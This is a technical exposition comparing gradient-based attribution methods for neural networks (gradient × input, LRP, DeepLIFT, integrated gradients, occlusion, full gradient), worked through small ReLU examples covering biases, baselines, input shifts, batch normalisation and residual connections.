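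**Biases in the denominator.** The denominator in the LRP rule equals the unit's activation only if it includes the bias exactly once. If software leaves the bias out, each active unit multiplies the relevance by z/(z − b), and the result can differ from gradient × input, as it did on network A. Ancona and colleagues print the rule with the bias inside the sum over a unit's inputs, which would count it once per input, but their proof counts it correctly. Neither error can occur in a network without biases.

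**Starting from the logit.** Suppose f is the logit of a two-class classifier, so the probability at (2, 1) is 1/(1 + e⁻⁷), or about 0.999. If LRP starts from this probability instead of from 7, its scores shrink by a factor of about seven, to about (1.14, −0.14). Gradient × input for the probability gives about (0.0073, −0.0009), because the probability is nearly flat there. The ranking is the same, but LRP's scores are about 157 times as large. Shrikumar and colleagues point out a worse problem at a logit of zero, where the probability is 0.5 and LRP has to distribute it among contributions that add up to zero.

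For classifiers with many classes, Shrikumar and colleagues also start from the logits, before the softmax, but they first adjust the last layer by subtracting from each weight the average of that unit's weights across all classes. A unit that only raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and after the adjustment it scores zero. LRP then agrees with gradient × input for the adjusted logit, not the original one.

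The cancellation requires an activation's output to equal its slope times its input. This holds for the ordinary ReLU and for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues state their result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at an input of z = 8 its slope is 0 while its output divided by its input is 6/8, so LRP passes relevance through a unit that blocks the gradient.

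### The line from zero to the input

Under these conditions, LRP equals gradient × input in ReLU networks with or without biases. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline, so they need further conditions to equal gradient × input. Having no biases and a baseline of zero is enough, because of a property called homogeneity.

A function f is homogeneous of degree 1 if f(αx) = αf(x) for every positive number α. Every part of a ReLU network without biases has this property. Multiplying the inputs of a weighted sum by α multiplies the sum by α. ReLU(αz) equals αReLU(z) because multiplying by a positive α does not change the sign of z. Scaling by α also preserves the order of the values in max-pooling, so the same unit is selected and the output is multiplied by α. The whole network is therefore homogeneous of degree 1 as well. In the example, halving the input to (1,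 0.5) halves h₁ to 0.5, h₂ to 2 and f to 3.5. The property need not hold for negative α. With α = −1, the input becomes (−2, −1), both ReLUs are inactive, and f is 0 rather than −7.

Two facts follow by differentiating f(αx) = αf(x). Differentiating with respect to α and then setting α = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x),

so the gradient × input scores add up to the output. This is Euler's theorem for degree 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, state it for ReLU networks without biases. (With biases, the output also includes a term for each bias.) Since f(0) = 0, the scores satisfy completeness with a zero baseline.

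Differentiating with respect to xᵢ instead gives α times the partial derivative at αx on the left and α times the partial derivative at x on the right. The factor cancels, so

∂f/∂xᵢ at αx = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x.

The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input. It is usually undefined at zero, where lines with different gradients meet, but a single point does not affect an integral. Integrated gradients multiplies xᵢ by the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along this line, so it gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In the example, the gradient is (4, −1) between zero and (2, 1), so the scores are (8, −1).

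DeepLIFT gives the same result. With a zero baseline and no biases, every hidden unit has a reference activation of zero. The multiplier of a ReLU is then ReLU(z)/z, which equals its slope, 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. In the example, both multipliers are 1 (1/1 and 4/4).

This last step depends on the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals LRP in any network without biases whose activation functions map zero to zero. Tanh meets this condition, but tanh(z)/z differs from the slope of tanh at z. In a tanh network without biases, LRP and DeepLIFT therefore agree with each other but generally not with gradient × input.

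Homogeneity also rules out the kind of saturation that motivated baselines. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from zero and levels off at x = 1, which it can do only because it has biases. Without biases, the scores add up to f(x), so they can't all be zero unless the output is zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method that assigns one number to each feature can have two desirable properties for every piecewise linear function: the numbers stay the same within each linear region, and the output can be recovered from the numbers and the input. With n features, the linear function in each region has n weights and a constant, so n numbers cannot describe it fully. In a ReLU network without biases, the constant is zero in every region, and the input gradient has both properties. It doesn't change within a region, and its dot product with the input equals the output.

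Because the scores depend only on the gradient, they do not depend on how the network computes its function. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) proves a general version of this for networks with ReLUs and similar activations. If two networks compute the same function in a neighbourhood of an input, they have the same gradient × input scores and the same total for the biases, even if their architectures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to DeepLIFT and LRP therefore does not apply to two ReLU networks without biases, provided that the baseline is zero and LRP meets the conditions above.

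The theorem does not cover inputs at which a ReLU receives exactly zero, because the function can have a kink there. At (1, 1) in the example, the sum inside h₁ is zero. The gradient is (4, −1) on the side where x₁ is larger and (1, 2) on the other side. Both inputs are 1, so the scores equal the gradients. Either pair adds up to the output of 3, so completeness doesn't determine which is right. Integrated gradients doesn't help either, because the whole line from zero to (1, 1) runs along the kink. Most software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 and reports (1, 2).

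### Homogeneous functions of other degrees

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general result. Suppose that f is homogeneous of degree k, meaning that f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for every positive α, with k at least 1. Then, with a zero baseline,

IGᵢ = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where IGᵢ is the integrated gradients score of feature i. For the proof, differentiate f(αx) = αᵏf(x) with respect to xᵢ and divide by α. The partial derivative at αx turns out to be αᵏ⁻¹ times the partial derivative at x, so the gradient grows along the line when k is greater than 1. Integrated gradients is therefore

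xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα,

and the integral is 1/k. By Euler's theorem, gradient × input adds up to k · f(x), which is k times too much.

Squaring the example's output gives a function of degree 2. At (2, 1) its value is 49 and its gradient is 2 · 7 · (4, −1) = (56, −14). Gradient × input gives (112, −14), which sums to 98. Integrated gradients gives half of that, (56, −7), which sums to 49. LRP and DeepLIFT also give (56, −7) if they treat the squaring as an activation, because z²/z = z is half of the slope 2z.

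Dividing every score by the same k doesn't change the ranking or the look of a rescaled heatmap, so the extra factor of k is visible only in the sum of the scores. A constant divisor can correct that sum only if the whole function has a single degree. For f(x) = x + x², gradient × input gives 3 instead of 2 at x = 1 and 21 instead of 12 at x = 3, so no single divisor corrects both.

Many current language models contain layers that apply an activation to one weighted sum of the input and multiply the result by another weighted sum of the same input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the activation with a fixed factor for each unit, leaving a product of two linear functions, which has degree 2. The paper uses Euler's theorem to explain why plain gradient × input violates completeness for such a layer. Halving the scores corrects the total for that layer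 on its own.

Hesse and colleagues were mainly interested in networks of degree 1, because integrated gradients then takes only one backward pass per input. They wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalise a model for relying on the wrong features, which requires new attributions at every step. To get a network of degree 1, they removed the biases from an ordinary network with suitable activations and pooling, and trained it without them.

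They tried this on an American health survey, training a small network to predict from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. Each training set contained only 100 people, and a penalty encouraged the network to concentrate its attributions on a few attributes. The network predicted better with the exact one-pass scores than with any other one-pass method they tested. Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over randomly drawn baselines, needed about 32 baselines per input to match that performance and did slightly better with more. This supports using exact scores in training, but the experiment didn't test whether the scores are good explanations for people.

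Removing the biases restricts what a network can compute. Its output for the zero input is always zero, so a classifier gives every class the same score for that input. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies all the logits by the same number, so the top class stays the same. This is convenient for low-contrast photographs, but a drawback when the class should depend on the input's overall magnitude.

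### Why occlusion gives a different answer

Setting x₁ to zero in the example changes the input from (2, 1) to (0, 1). This switches h₁ off and reduces h₂ to 2, so f falls from 7 to 2 and the occlusion score of x₁ is 5. Setting x₂ to zero gives the input (2, 0), where both hidden units are 2 and f is 8, so the score of x₂ is 7 − 8 = −1.

| Method, zero baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
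| Gradient × input | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| LRP, negligible ε | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Homogeneity applies when all the features shrink by the same factor. Occlusion shrinks only one feature, which can switch ReLUs on or off even in a network without biases. As x₁ falls from 2 to 0 with x₂ fixed at 1, the difference x₁ − x₂ reaches zero at x₁ = 1. At that point h₁ becomes inactive and the slope of f with respect to x₁ drops from 4 to 1.

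Ancona and colleagues write the occlusion score as the feature's value times its average partial derivative along this path. Here the average is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the occlusion score is 2 × 2.5 = 5. Gradient × input uses the slope of 4 for the whole path and gives 2 × 4 = 8. The two methods agree for x₂ because both ReLUs stay active as x₂ falls from 1 to 0, which keeps the slope at −1.

Occlusion agrees with the other methods whenever removing a feature doesn't switch any unit on or off. It also agrees if each ReLU depends on only one feature, as in ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), because changing one feature then doesn't change the slopes for the other features.

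The score of 8 for x₁ is larger than the entire output of 7, while removing x₁ would lower f by 5. The score is x₁'s contribution as both features grow together from zero, with h₁ active from the start. Four methods agree on this score, but that is not extra evidence for it, because all four do the same calculation in this network.

The difference can affect whether a feature appears to matter. The network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no biases and computes min(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs. This is the earlier example in which integrated gradients assigns attribution only to the smaller input. At (1, 3), all four methods give (1, 0), but occlusion gives (1, 1) because removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.

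## How biases and baselines break the agreement

In a ReLU network without biases, no ReLU switches between active and inactive along the straight line from zero to the input. A bias can make a unit switch partway along that line. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the input, so it doesn't account for the switch, whereas integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do.

### One bias in the two-unit network

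Suppose that the first hidden unit of the earlier example has a bias of −0.5 and everything else stays the same:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), f = 3h₁ + h₂.

At (2, 1), h₁ is now 0.5 instead of 1, h₂ is still 4, and f falls from 7 to 5.5. Both units are still active, so the gradient is (4, −1) and gradient × input gives (8, −1), as before. These scores add up to 7, but they should add up to 5.5 because the output at the zero baseline is 0.

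Integrated gradients evaluates the gradient at the inputs (2α, α). At these points, the sum inside h₁ is α − 0.5, so h₁ is inactive on the first half of the line and active on the second. The gradient is (1, 2) on the first half and (4, −1) on the second, so the average gradient is (2.5, 0.5). Multiplying by the input gives (5, 0.5).

DeepLIFT gives the same scores. The input of h₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.5 while its output rises from 0 to 0.5, so its multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier of x₁ is then 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and that of x₂ is −3 × 0.5 + 2 = 0.5.

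| Method, zero baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| LRP, bias left out | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Occlusion | 3.5 | −1 | 2.5 |

The score of x₂ changes sign, and either sign can be justified. A small increase in x₂ at (2, 1) lowers f. Between zero and (2, 1), however, x₂ raises h₂ the whole way and lowers h₁ only in the second half, so its net contribution is positive.

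As the bias grows in size, the two methods disagree more, until h₁ switches off and they agree exactly. With a bias of −b, where b is between 0 and 1, integrated gradients gives (8 − 6b, 3b − 1), so its scores move gradually from (8, −1) to (2, 2), and the score of x₂ changes sign at b = 1/3. Gradient × input stays at (8, −1) until b reaches 1, where h₁ switches off and the scores jump to (2, 2).

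A bias of +0.5 does not break the agreement, because it keeps h₁ active on the whole line from the baseline to the input. The output f is 8.5 at the input and 1.5 at the baseline, and gradient × input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give (8, −1), which adds up to the difference of 7. The disagreement comes from a ReLU switching on or off along that line, so a bias matters only if it causes a switch.

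### DeepLIFT is not gradient × input

Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) write in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, that previous work showed DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to be equivalent to gradient × input. But Ancona and colleagues, whom they cite, proved only that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions and approximate each other under others. The two-unit network with a bias of −0.5 is a counterexample to the claim that they are always equivalent.

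The tutorial also contains an argument against it, since Nielsen and colleagues explain that DeepLIFT was designed to solve the saturation problem, which gradient × input does not. The sums of the two methods' attributions can also differ, because DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) also states, while gradient × input need not when the network has biases.

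A correct version of the claim is that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals gradient × input in a ReLU network if no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the input. This covers linear models and every ReLU network without biases. For linear models, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) explicitly assumes a zero baseline and shows that DeepLIFT, gradient × input, occlusion and integrated gradients then all give the Shapley values. These values average each feature's effect over every order of switching the features from baseline to input. The tutorial's formulas for LRP happen to leave out the biases, and its claim about DeepLIFT would hold for a ReLU network without biases if the baseline were zero.

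### The gap in trained image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues measured the disagreement in three well-known image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet-50 without normalisation layers. (Batch normalisation, which most residual networks use, brings in biases of its own.) They trained each network on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million photographs, once with biases and once without, and compared gradient × input with integrated gradients on the validation images. The measure was the mean over all features and images of

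|IGᵢ − xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ| / |IGᵢ|.

They also recorded top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Difference with biases (%) | Difference without (%) | Top-5 with biases (%) | Top-5 without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0 | 1.2 | 79.21 | 78.54 |
| VGG16 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 90.44 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 92.56 | 91.12 |

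Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.67, 0.19 and 1.44 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues found these drops surprisingly small and guess that the networks make up for the missing biases by learning some kind of averaging across a layer. They attribute the small remaining differences between the methods to the numerical approximation of the integral.

The percentages for the ordinary networks are harder to interpret. A heatmap of all zeros would differ from integrated gradients by exactly 100 per cent on this measure, so 98 per cent is a very poor match. But the measure weights every feature equally, however small its score. In the two-unit example, the difference is 60 per cent for x₁ and 300 per cent for x₂, although the absolute error for x₂ is half as large. The measurements therefore show that the two sets of scores are far apart, but not how differently they rank the pixels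 or which set is better.

A second experiment shows the same effect in the heatmaps. Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of photographs by multiplying them by a factor below 1. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the version without biases kept its accuracy, as homogeneity requires. For a picture of a reflex camera at 0.3 times its original contrast, the bias-free network's heatmaps stayed the same up to scale. The ordinary network's heatmaps changed with the contrast and differed between the two methods.

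### Giving the biases their own scores

In the two-unit network, the bias accounts for the whole discrepancy between 7 and 5.5. The output rises at a rate of 3 as the bias of h₁ increases, so the bias of −0.5 contributes −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, and 8 − 1 − 1.5 = 5.5. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this works in every ReLU network:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ,

where k runs over all the biases.

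To prove this, we replace each bias with an extra input fixed at 1 and connected with weight bₖ. The network now has no biases, so it is homogeneous of degree 1 in the original and extra inputs together. By Euler's theorem, gradient × input, summed over all these inputs, equals the output. The partial derivative with respect to extra input k is bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ. Because that input is 1, this is also its gradient × input, and adding these terms over k gives the second sum.

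Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient and the bias terms together the "full gradient". They extend it to networks with other constants, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, and report that these "implicit biases" are often much larger than the ordinary ones. For activations other than ReLU, they define the implicit bias as the activation's output minus its slope times its input. The terms then add up to the network's output by definition, so completeness is not evidence for the method in such networks.

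Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the bias's effect among the features instead of listing it separately. The scores change from (8, −1) to (5, 0.5), and these changes of −3 and +1.5 add up to the missing −1.5. The weighted inputs to h₁ are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so x₁ receives 2 times the bias term (−3) and x₂ receives −1 times it (+1.5).

A long list of bias terms is hard for most people to read as an explanation. A convolutional layer applies each bias at every position in the image, so the terms for that bias form a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad heatmap takes the absolute value of gradient × input and of each of these pictures, rescales them all to run from 0 to 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. In their examples, the heatmap covers the interior of an object as well as its edges. But after taking absolute values and rescaling, the scores no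 longer add up to the exact total, and the heatmap leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. The best processing also depends on the task. When Srinivas and Fleuret used the scores to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, keeping the signs worked better on average than taking absolute values, though the spread between images was larger than the improvement.

### Why scores cannot be both constant and complete

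The full gradient has one number per feature and one per bias. Srinivas and Fleuret justify the extra numbers with the impossibility result mentioned earlier, that an attribution with only one number per feature cannot, in general, be both complete and constant within each linear region.

Their definition of completeness is weaker than the usual one. It doesn't require the scores to add up to the output, only that some fixed rule can recover the output from the scores and the input. Under the usual definition the conflict is immediate, because constant scores have a constant sum, while the output generally varies within a region. Under the weaker one, the input gradient of a ReLU network without biases is complete. The proof shows that biases make even the weaker version impossible:

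1. Within one region, the function is wᵀx + b, which has n weights and one constant.
2. If the scores are constant there, they depend only on w and b. There are n scores for n + 1 numbers, so two different functions must share the same scores.
3. A rule that uses only the scores and the input must give both functions the same output at every point of the region.
4. Two linear functions with the same outputs throughout a region have the same weights and the same constant, which contradicts step 2.

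With one feature, the functions 2x and 2x + 1 both have a slope of 2, so the slope and x alone don't determine whether the output at x = 3 is 6 or 7.

Adding a baseline x′ does not remove the difficulty. The rule can then also use the scores at x′ and has to recover only f(x) − f(x′), but this still requires the difference between the constants of the regions containing x and x′, which the scores do not determine in general. Srinivas and Fleuret list the exceptions: the function has no biases, it is linear throughout, or the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

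Step 2 of the proof relies on the unstated assumption that the scores vary continuously with the weights. Without it, a single real number could encode two others by interleaving their digits. No attribution method in use does anything like this, so the gap is harmless in practice.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that complete methods can give counter-intuitive results. Their example function equals x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients ranks x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5), ranks the features equally at (2, 2) and ranks x₁ first at (4, 4), even though the function's slope is 3 in x₁ and 1 in x₂ at all three points.

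This function is a poor test case because it is discontinuous. At (1, 1.1) it is 0, while at (1, 1) it is 4, and no ReLU network can jump like that. The following network has no jumps and computes the same values along the diagonal:

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1).

| Input | f | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (4.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) |
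| (2, 2) | 8 | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (12, 4) | (10, 6) |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores as in the original example, so the discontinuity doesn't cause the change in ranking. The new formula is a sum of one function of x₁ and one function of x₂, so each feature's share is the value of its own function. At 1.5, the function of x₁ equals 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the function of x₂ equals 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Occlusion gives the same shares. x₂ contributed more up to that point, even though x₁ has the steeper slope there.

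The gradient × input scores also add up to the output in all three rows, because the two bias terms, −2 and +2, cancel. But at (1.5, 1.5) the score for x₁ is 4.5, although setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 2.5. So gradient × input can pass a completeness check in a network with biases and still divide the output incorrectly among the inputs.

### Saturation

In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat above x = 1, gradient × input gives x a score of zero at x = 2. Sundararajan and colleagues rule this out with their sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. Any complete attribution to the features satisfies this axiom.

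Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x a score of exactly 1 at every input above 1, because the slope is 1 on a fraction 1/x of the line from 0 to x and 0 on the rest, and x · 1/x = 1. DeepLIFT also gives 1. The full gradient is also complete, but it gives x a score of 0, the constant at the front of the formula a score of 1, and the bias inside the ReLU a score of 0.

The full gradient correctly describes the flat part, where the function is the constant 1. But it does not explain why the output is 1 rather than 0, a difference due entirely to the change in x. Srinivas and Fleuret still prefer it because integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem only if the baseline lies outside the flat region. At x = 2 with a baseline of 1.5, for example, the output is the same at both points, so integrated gradients also gives x a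 score of zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that saturation makes gradient × input highlight irrelevant parts of photographs, such as one of a fireboat. They compared the heatmaps by eye, which is weaker evidence than the one-unit function, where anyone can check the right answer.

### Choosing a baseline

Changing the baseline can change the sign of a score without any saturation. In the two-unit network with a bias of −0.5, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give these scores at (2, 1):

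| Baseline | f at the baseline | Change in f | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness. With the baseline (1, 0), h₁ is active along the whole path, so x₂ lowers the output from the start and gets a negative score. In the last row, x₂ gets a score of zero because its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

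Integrated gradients with a black baseline therefore gives every black pixel a score of zero, just as gradient × input did for the empty pixels of the handwritten four. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the zero baseline built into their bias-free networks can mislead in a similar way.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) argues that the baseline should hold the value a feature would take if it were missing. Neither zero nor the mean always meets that standard. In patient data, for example, a blood pressure of zero doesn't mean that nobody measured it.

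Sundararajan and colleagues add that a good baseline needs more than a score near zero. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but using it as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant would leave traces of the microscope in the heatmap. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, so that any feature visible in the heatmap comes from the input. Random noise meets this condition as well as a black image does. They prefer black partly because it can give cleaner edges, which improves the heatmap's appearance but has little to do with whether the scores are correct.

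They defend the zero baseline differently for text. Networks represent words as vectors, and a vector of zeros corresponds to no actual word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. This is plausible, but it may not hold for every network, so a user would have to check it for their own.

### Shifting the input

Srinivas and Fleuret observe that critics of the two families of methods appeal to opposite principles. The saturation argument against gradients is that they don't reflect how the output reached its present level, while the best-known argument against attributions is that they change when the network's behaviour has not.

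Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. To compensate, they built a second network with the same weights and new biases in the first layer. If the shift is m and a unit has weights w and bias b, its new bias is b − wᵀm. The sum inside the unit is then the same as before:

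wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b.

The two networks classify corresponding images identically, with 98.3 per cent accuracy, and have identical input gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also produce identical heatmaps for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

The input gradient passed this test. Gradient × input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moved from 0 to −1 with the images.

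A less uniform shift defeated the black baseline too. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of integrated gradients with either baseline. They could even choose what the heatmap would show. For a chosen digit x and a desired picture s, they set the shift to

mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ,

so that gradient × input for the shifted digit, (xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, equals sᵢ. They used a hand-drawn cat and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps of every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution, which works with covariances in the data. Adding a constant to the data doesn't change a covariance.

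In the two-unit network with a bias of −0.5, adding 1 to both features moves the input from (2, 1) to (3, 2). The bias of h₁ stays at −0.5 because the two shifts cancel in x₁ − x₂, and the bias of h₂ becomes −3. The output is still 5.5.

| Method | Original, at (2, 1) | Shifted, at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (8, −1) | (12, −2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) in both | (5, 0.5) | (6.21, −0.71) |
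| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted to (1, 1) | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) |

The scores change in the third row because it compares the input with two different baselines. Zero in the shifted network corresponds to (−1, −1) in the original. The last row uses the shifted version of the original baseline, and the scores stay the same.

This holds for any network and any constant shift m. If the input and the baseline both shift by m, their difference stays the same. Each point on the new line between them is an old point plus m, and the second network has the same gradient there as the first had at the old point. Integrated gradients therefore multiplies the same differences by the same average gradients, so it gives the same attributions.

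*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proved a more general version six years before the test appeared. That version covers integrated gradients under its older name, the Aumann-Shapley method, and allows features to be rescaled as well as shifted. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists this property, affine scale invariance, as desirable. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) illustrates it with a model that takes a temperature as input. The scores should be the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius if the user converts the baseline too.

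The same reply applies to the checkerboard and the cat. The shifted version of the original black image is the black image with the checkerboard or the cat added, not a uniformly dark image. With that baseline, integrated gradients gives its original heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues partly concede this when they say that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods.

The test remains a fair criticism of gradient × input and LRP, which have a fixed baseline of zero. It is also a practical warning about software that defaults to a baseline of zeros regardless of the preprocessing. The resulting error is easy to see in a heatmap of a digit but, as Kindermans and colleagues point out, might go unnoticed with audio or text.

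However, the input gradient passes the test only because the test shifts the features without rescaling them. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for each degree Fahrenheit. Its gradient is then 1 in Fahrenheit and 1.8 in Celsius. At 68 °F, which is 20 °C, gradient × input gives 68 in Fahrenheit and 36 in Celsius, because 0 °F and 0 °C are different temperatures. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 50 °F, or 10 °C, gives 18 in both units.

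## Skip connections

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that compute y = x + F(x), where F usually contains two or three convolutional layers. The link that carries x around F is the skip connection. Unlike a bias, a skip connection does not make the attribution methods disagree, but it multiplies the number of paths through the network and requires LRP to divide relevance between x and F(x). Under several published rules for this division, LRP no longer gives the same result as gradient × input.

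### Paths through a residual network

The derivative of y with respect to x is I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F. For two blocks in a row, the chain rule gives

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

The four terms correspond to the four routes through the network: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. A network with L blocks has 2ᴸ routes, so ResNet-50, with 16 blocks, has 65,536. Each route that enters a block splits further into paths through the block's units.

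Two details of ResNet-50 change the factors but not their number. A ReLU follows each addition and multiplies the factor by a diagonal matrix with ones for active units and zeros for inactive ones. In some blocks, the output has a different size from the input, so the skip applies a weight matrix to x, and that matrix replaces I in the factor.

The earlier path formula still holds for networks with skip connections. An ordinary skip is a connection with weight 1 and no activation, so it contributes a factor of 1 to every path that uses it. This factor stays the same when LRP or DeepLIFT replaces the activation slopes, because addition has no activation slope to replace.

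Adding two piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function. Adding two functions that are homogeneous of the same degree keeps the degree. The skip has degree 1, so if the block also has degree 1, then

αx + F(αx) = α(x + F(x)).

This would not hold for a block of degree 2. For example, the earlier function x + x² is a skip connection around a squaring step, and it has no single degree.

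In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients still agree at a zero baseline, however many skip connections the network has. One example is the bias-free ResNet-50 of Hesse and colleagues, which has a gap of 0.0 per cent.

With biases, gradient × input and the bias terms of the full gradient still add up to the output. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, call this property FullGrad-completeness and prove that sums and compositions of functions with this property also have it. For a sum f₁ + f₂, this follows from adding the equations for f₁ and f₂, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. A chain of residual blocks therefore has the property if its parts do.

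Mehri and colleagues argue that this property explains why gradient-based attribution succeeds on convolutional networks. The property is weak support for their claim, because even the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has it.

### Batch normalisation

Most residual networks normalise the output of each convolution. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, so the result for one image depends on the others. After training, the software uses a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ instead. With a learned scale γ and a learned shift β, the layer then computes

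γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)z + (β − γμ/σ).

At inference, batch normalisation applies a fixed scale and bias to each channel. The bias is usually non-zero even when the learned shift β is zero, because the running mean μ contributes to it. Programmers often omit biases from convolutions followed by batch normalisation, since β makes them redundant. A ResNet can therefore have no biases in its convolutions and still add a constant in every layer.

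If we normalise the sum x₁ − x₂ in the two-unit network without biases, using μ = 0.5, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the first hidden unit becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). Gradient × input and integrated gradients then disagree exactly as they did with the ordinary bias of −0.5.

Batch normalisation, not the skips, therefore causes the disagreement in a ResNet whose convolutions have no biases. If all the constants from normalisation were zero, the only bias left would be in the last layer. That bias shifts the logit without affecting any gradient, so the two methods would agree with every skip in place. This conclusion is deduced from homogeneity, not measured, and it does not give the size of the gap in a particular network.

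LRP's results also depend on how it handles batch normalisation layers. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, pass relevance through these layers unchanged, which amounts to leaving the bias out of the denominator. In the two-unit network, leaving it out gives (5, 0.5) and including it gives (8, −1). Two LRP implementations can give different attributions for the same ResNet for this reason alone.

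### Sharing relevance at a sum

When LRP reaches an addition, it has to split the relevance of the sum between the skip and the block. The smallest useful example has one output of one block:

y = x₁ − ReLU(1.5x₂), f = 4y.

The skip connection carries x₁, and the block adds −ReLU(1.5x₂). At (2, 1), the skip contributes 2 and the block contributes −1.5, so y is 0.5 and f is 2. The gradient is (4, −6), so gradient × input is (8, −6).

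The basic LRP rule treats the addition as a linear layer whose weights are both 1. The skip receives 2/0.5 of the relevance of 2, which is 8, and the block receives −1.5/0.5 of it, which is −6. Other rules divide the relevance equally or in proportion to absolute size:

| Sharing rule at the sum | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to signed value | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Equally | 1 | 1 | 2 |
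| In proportion to absolute size | 1.14 | 0.86 | 2 |

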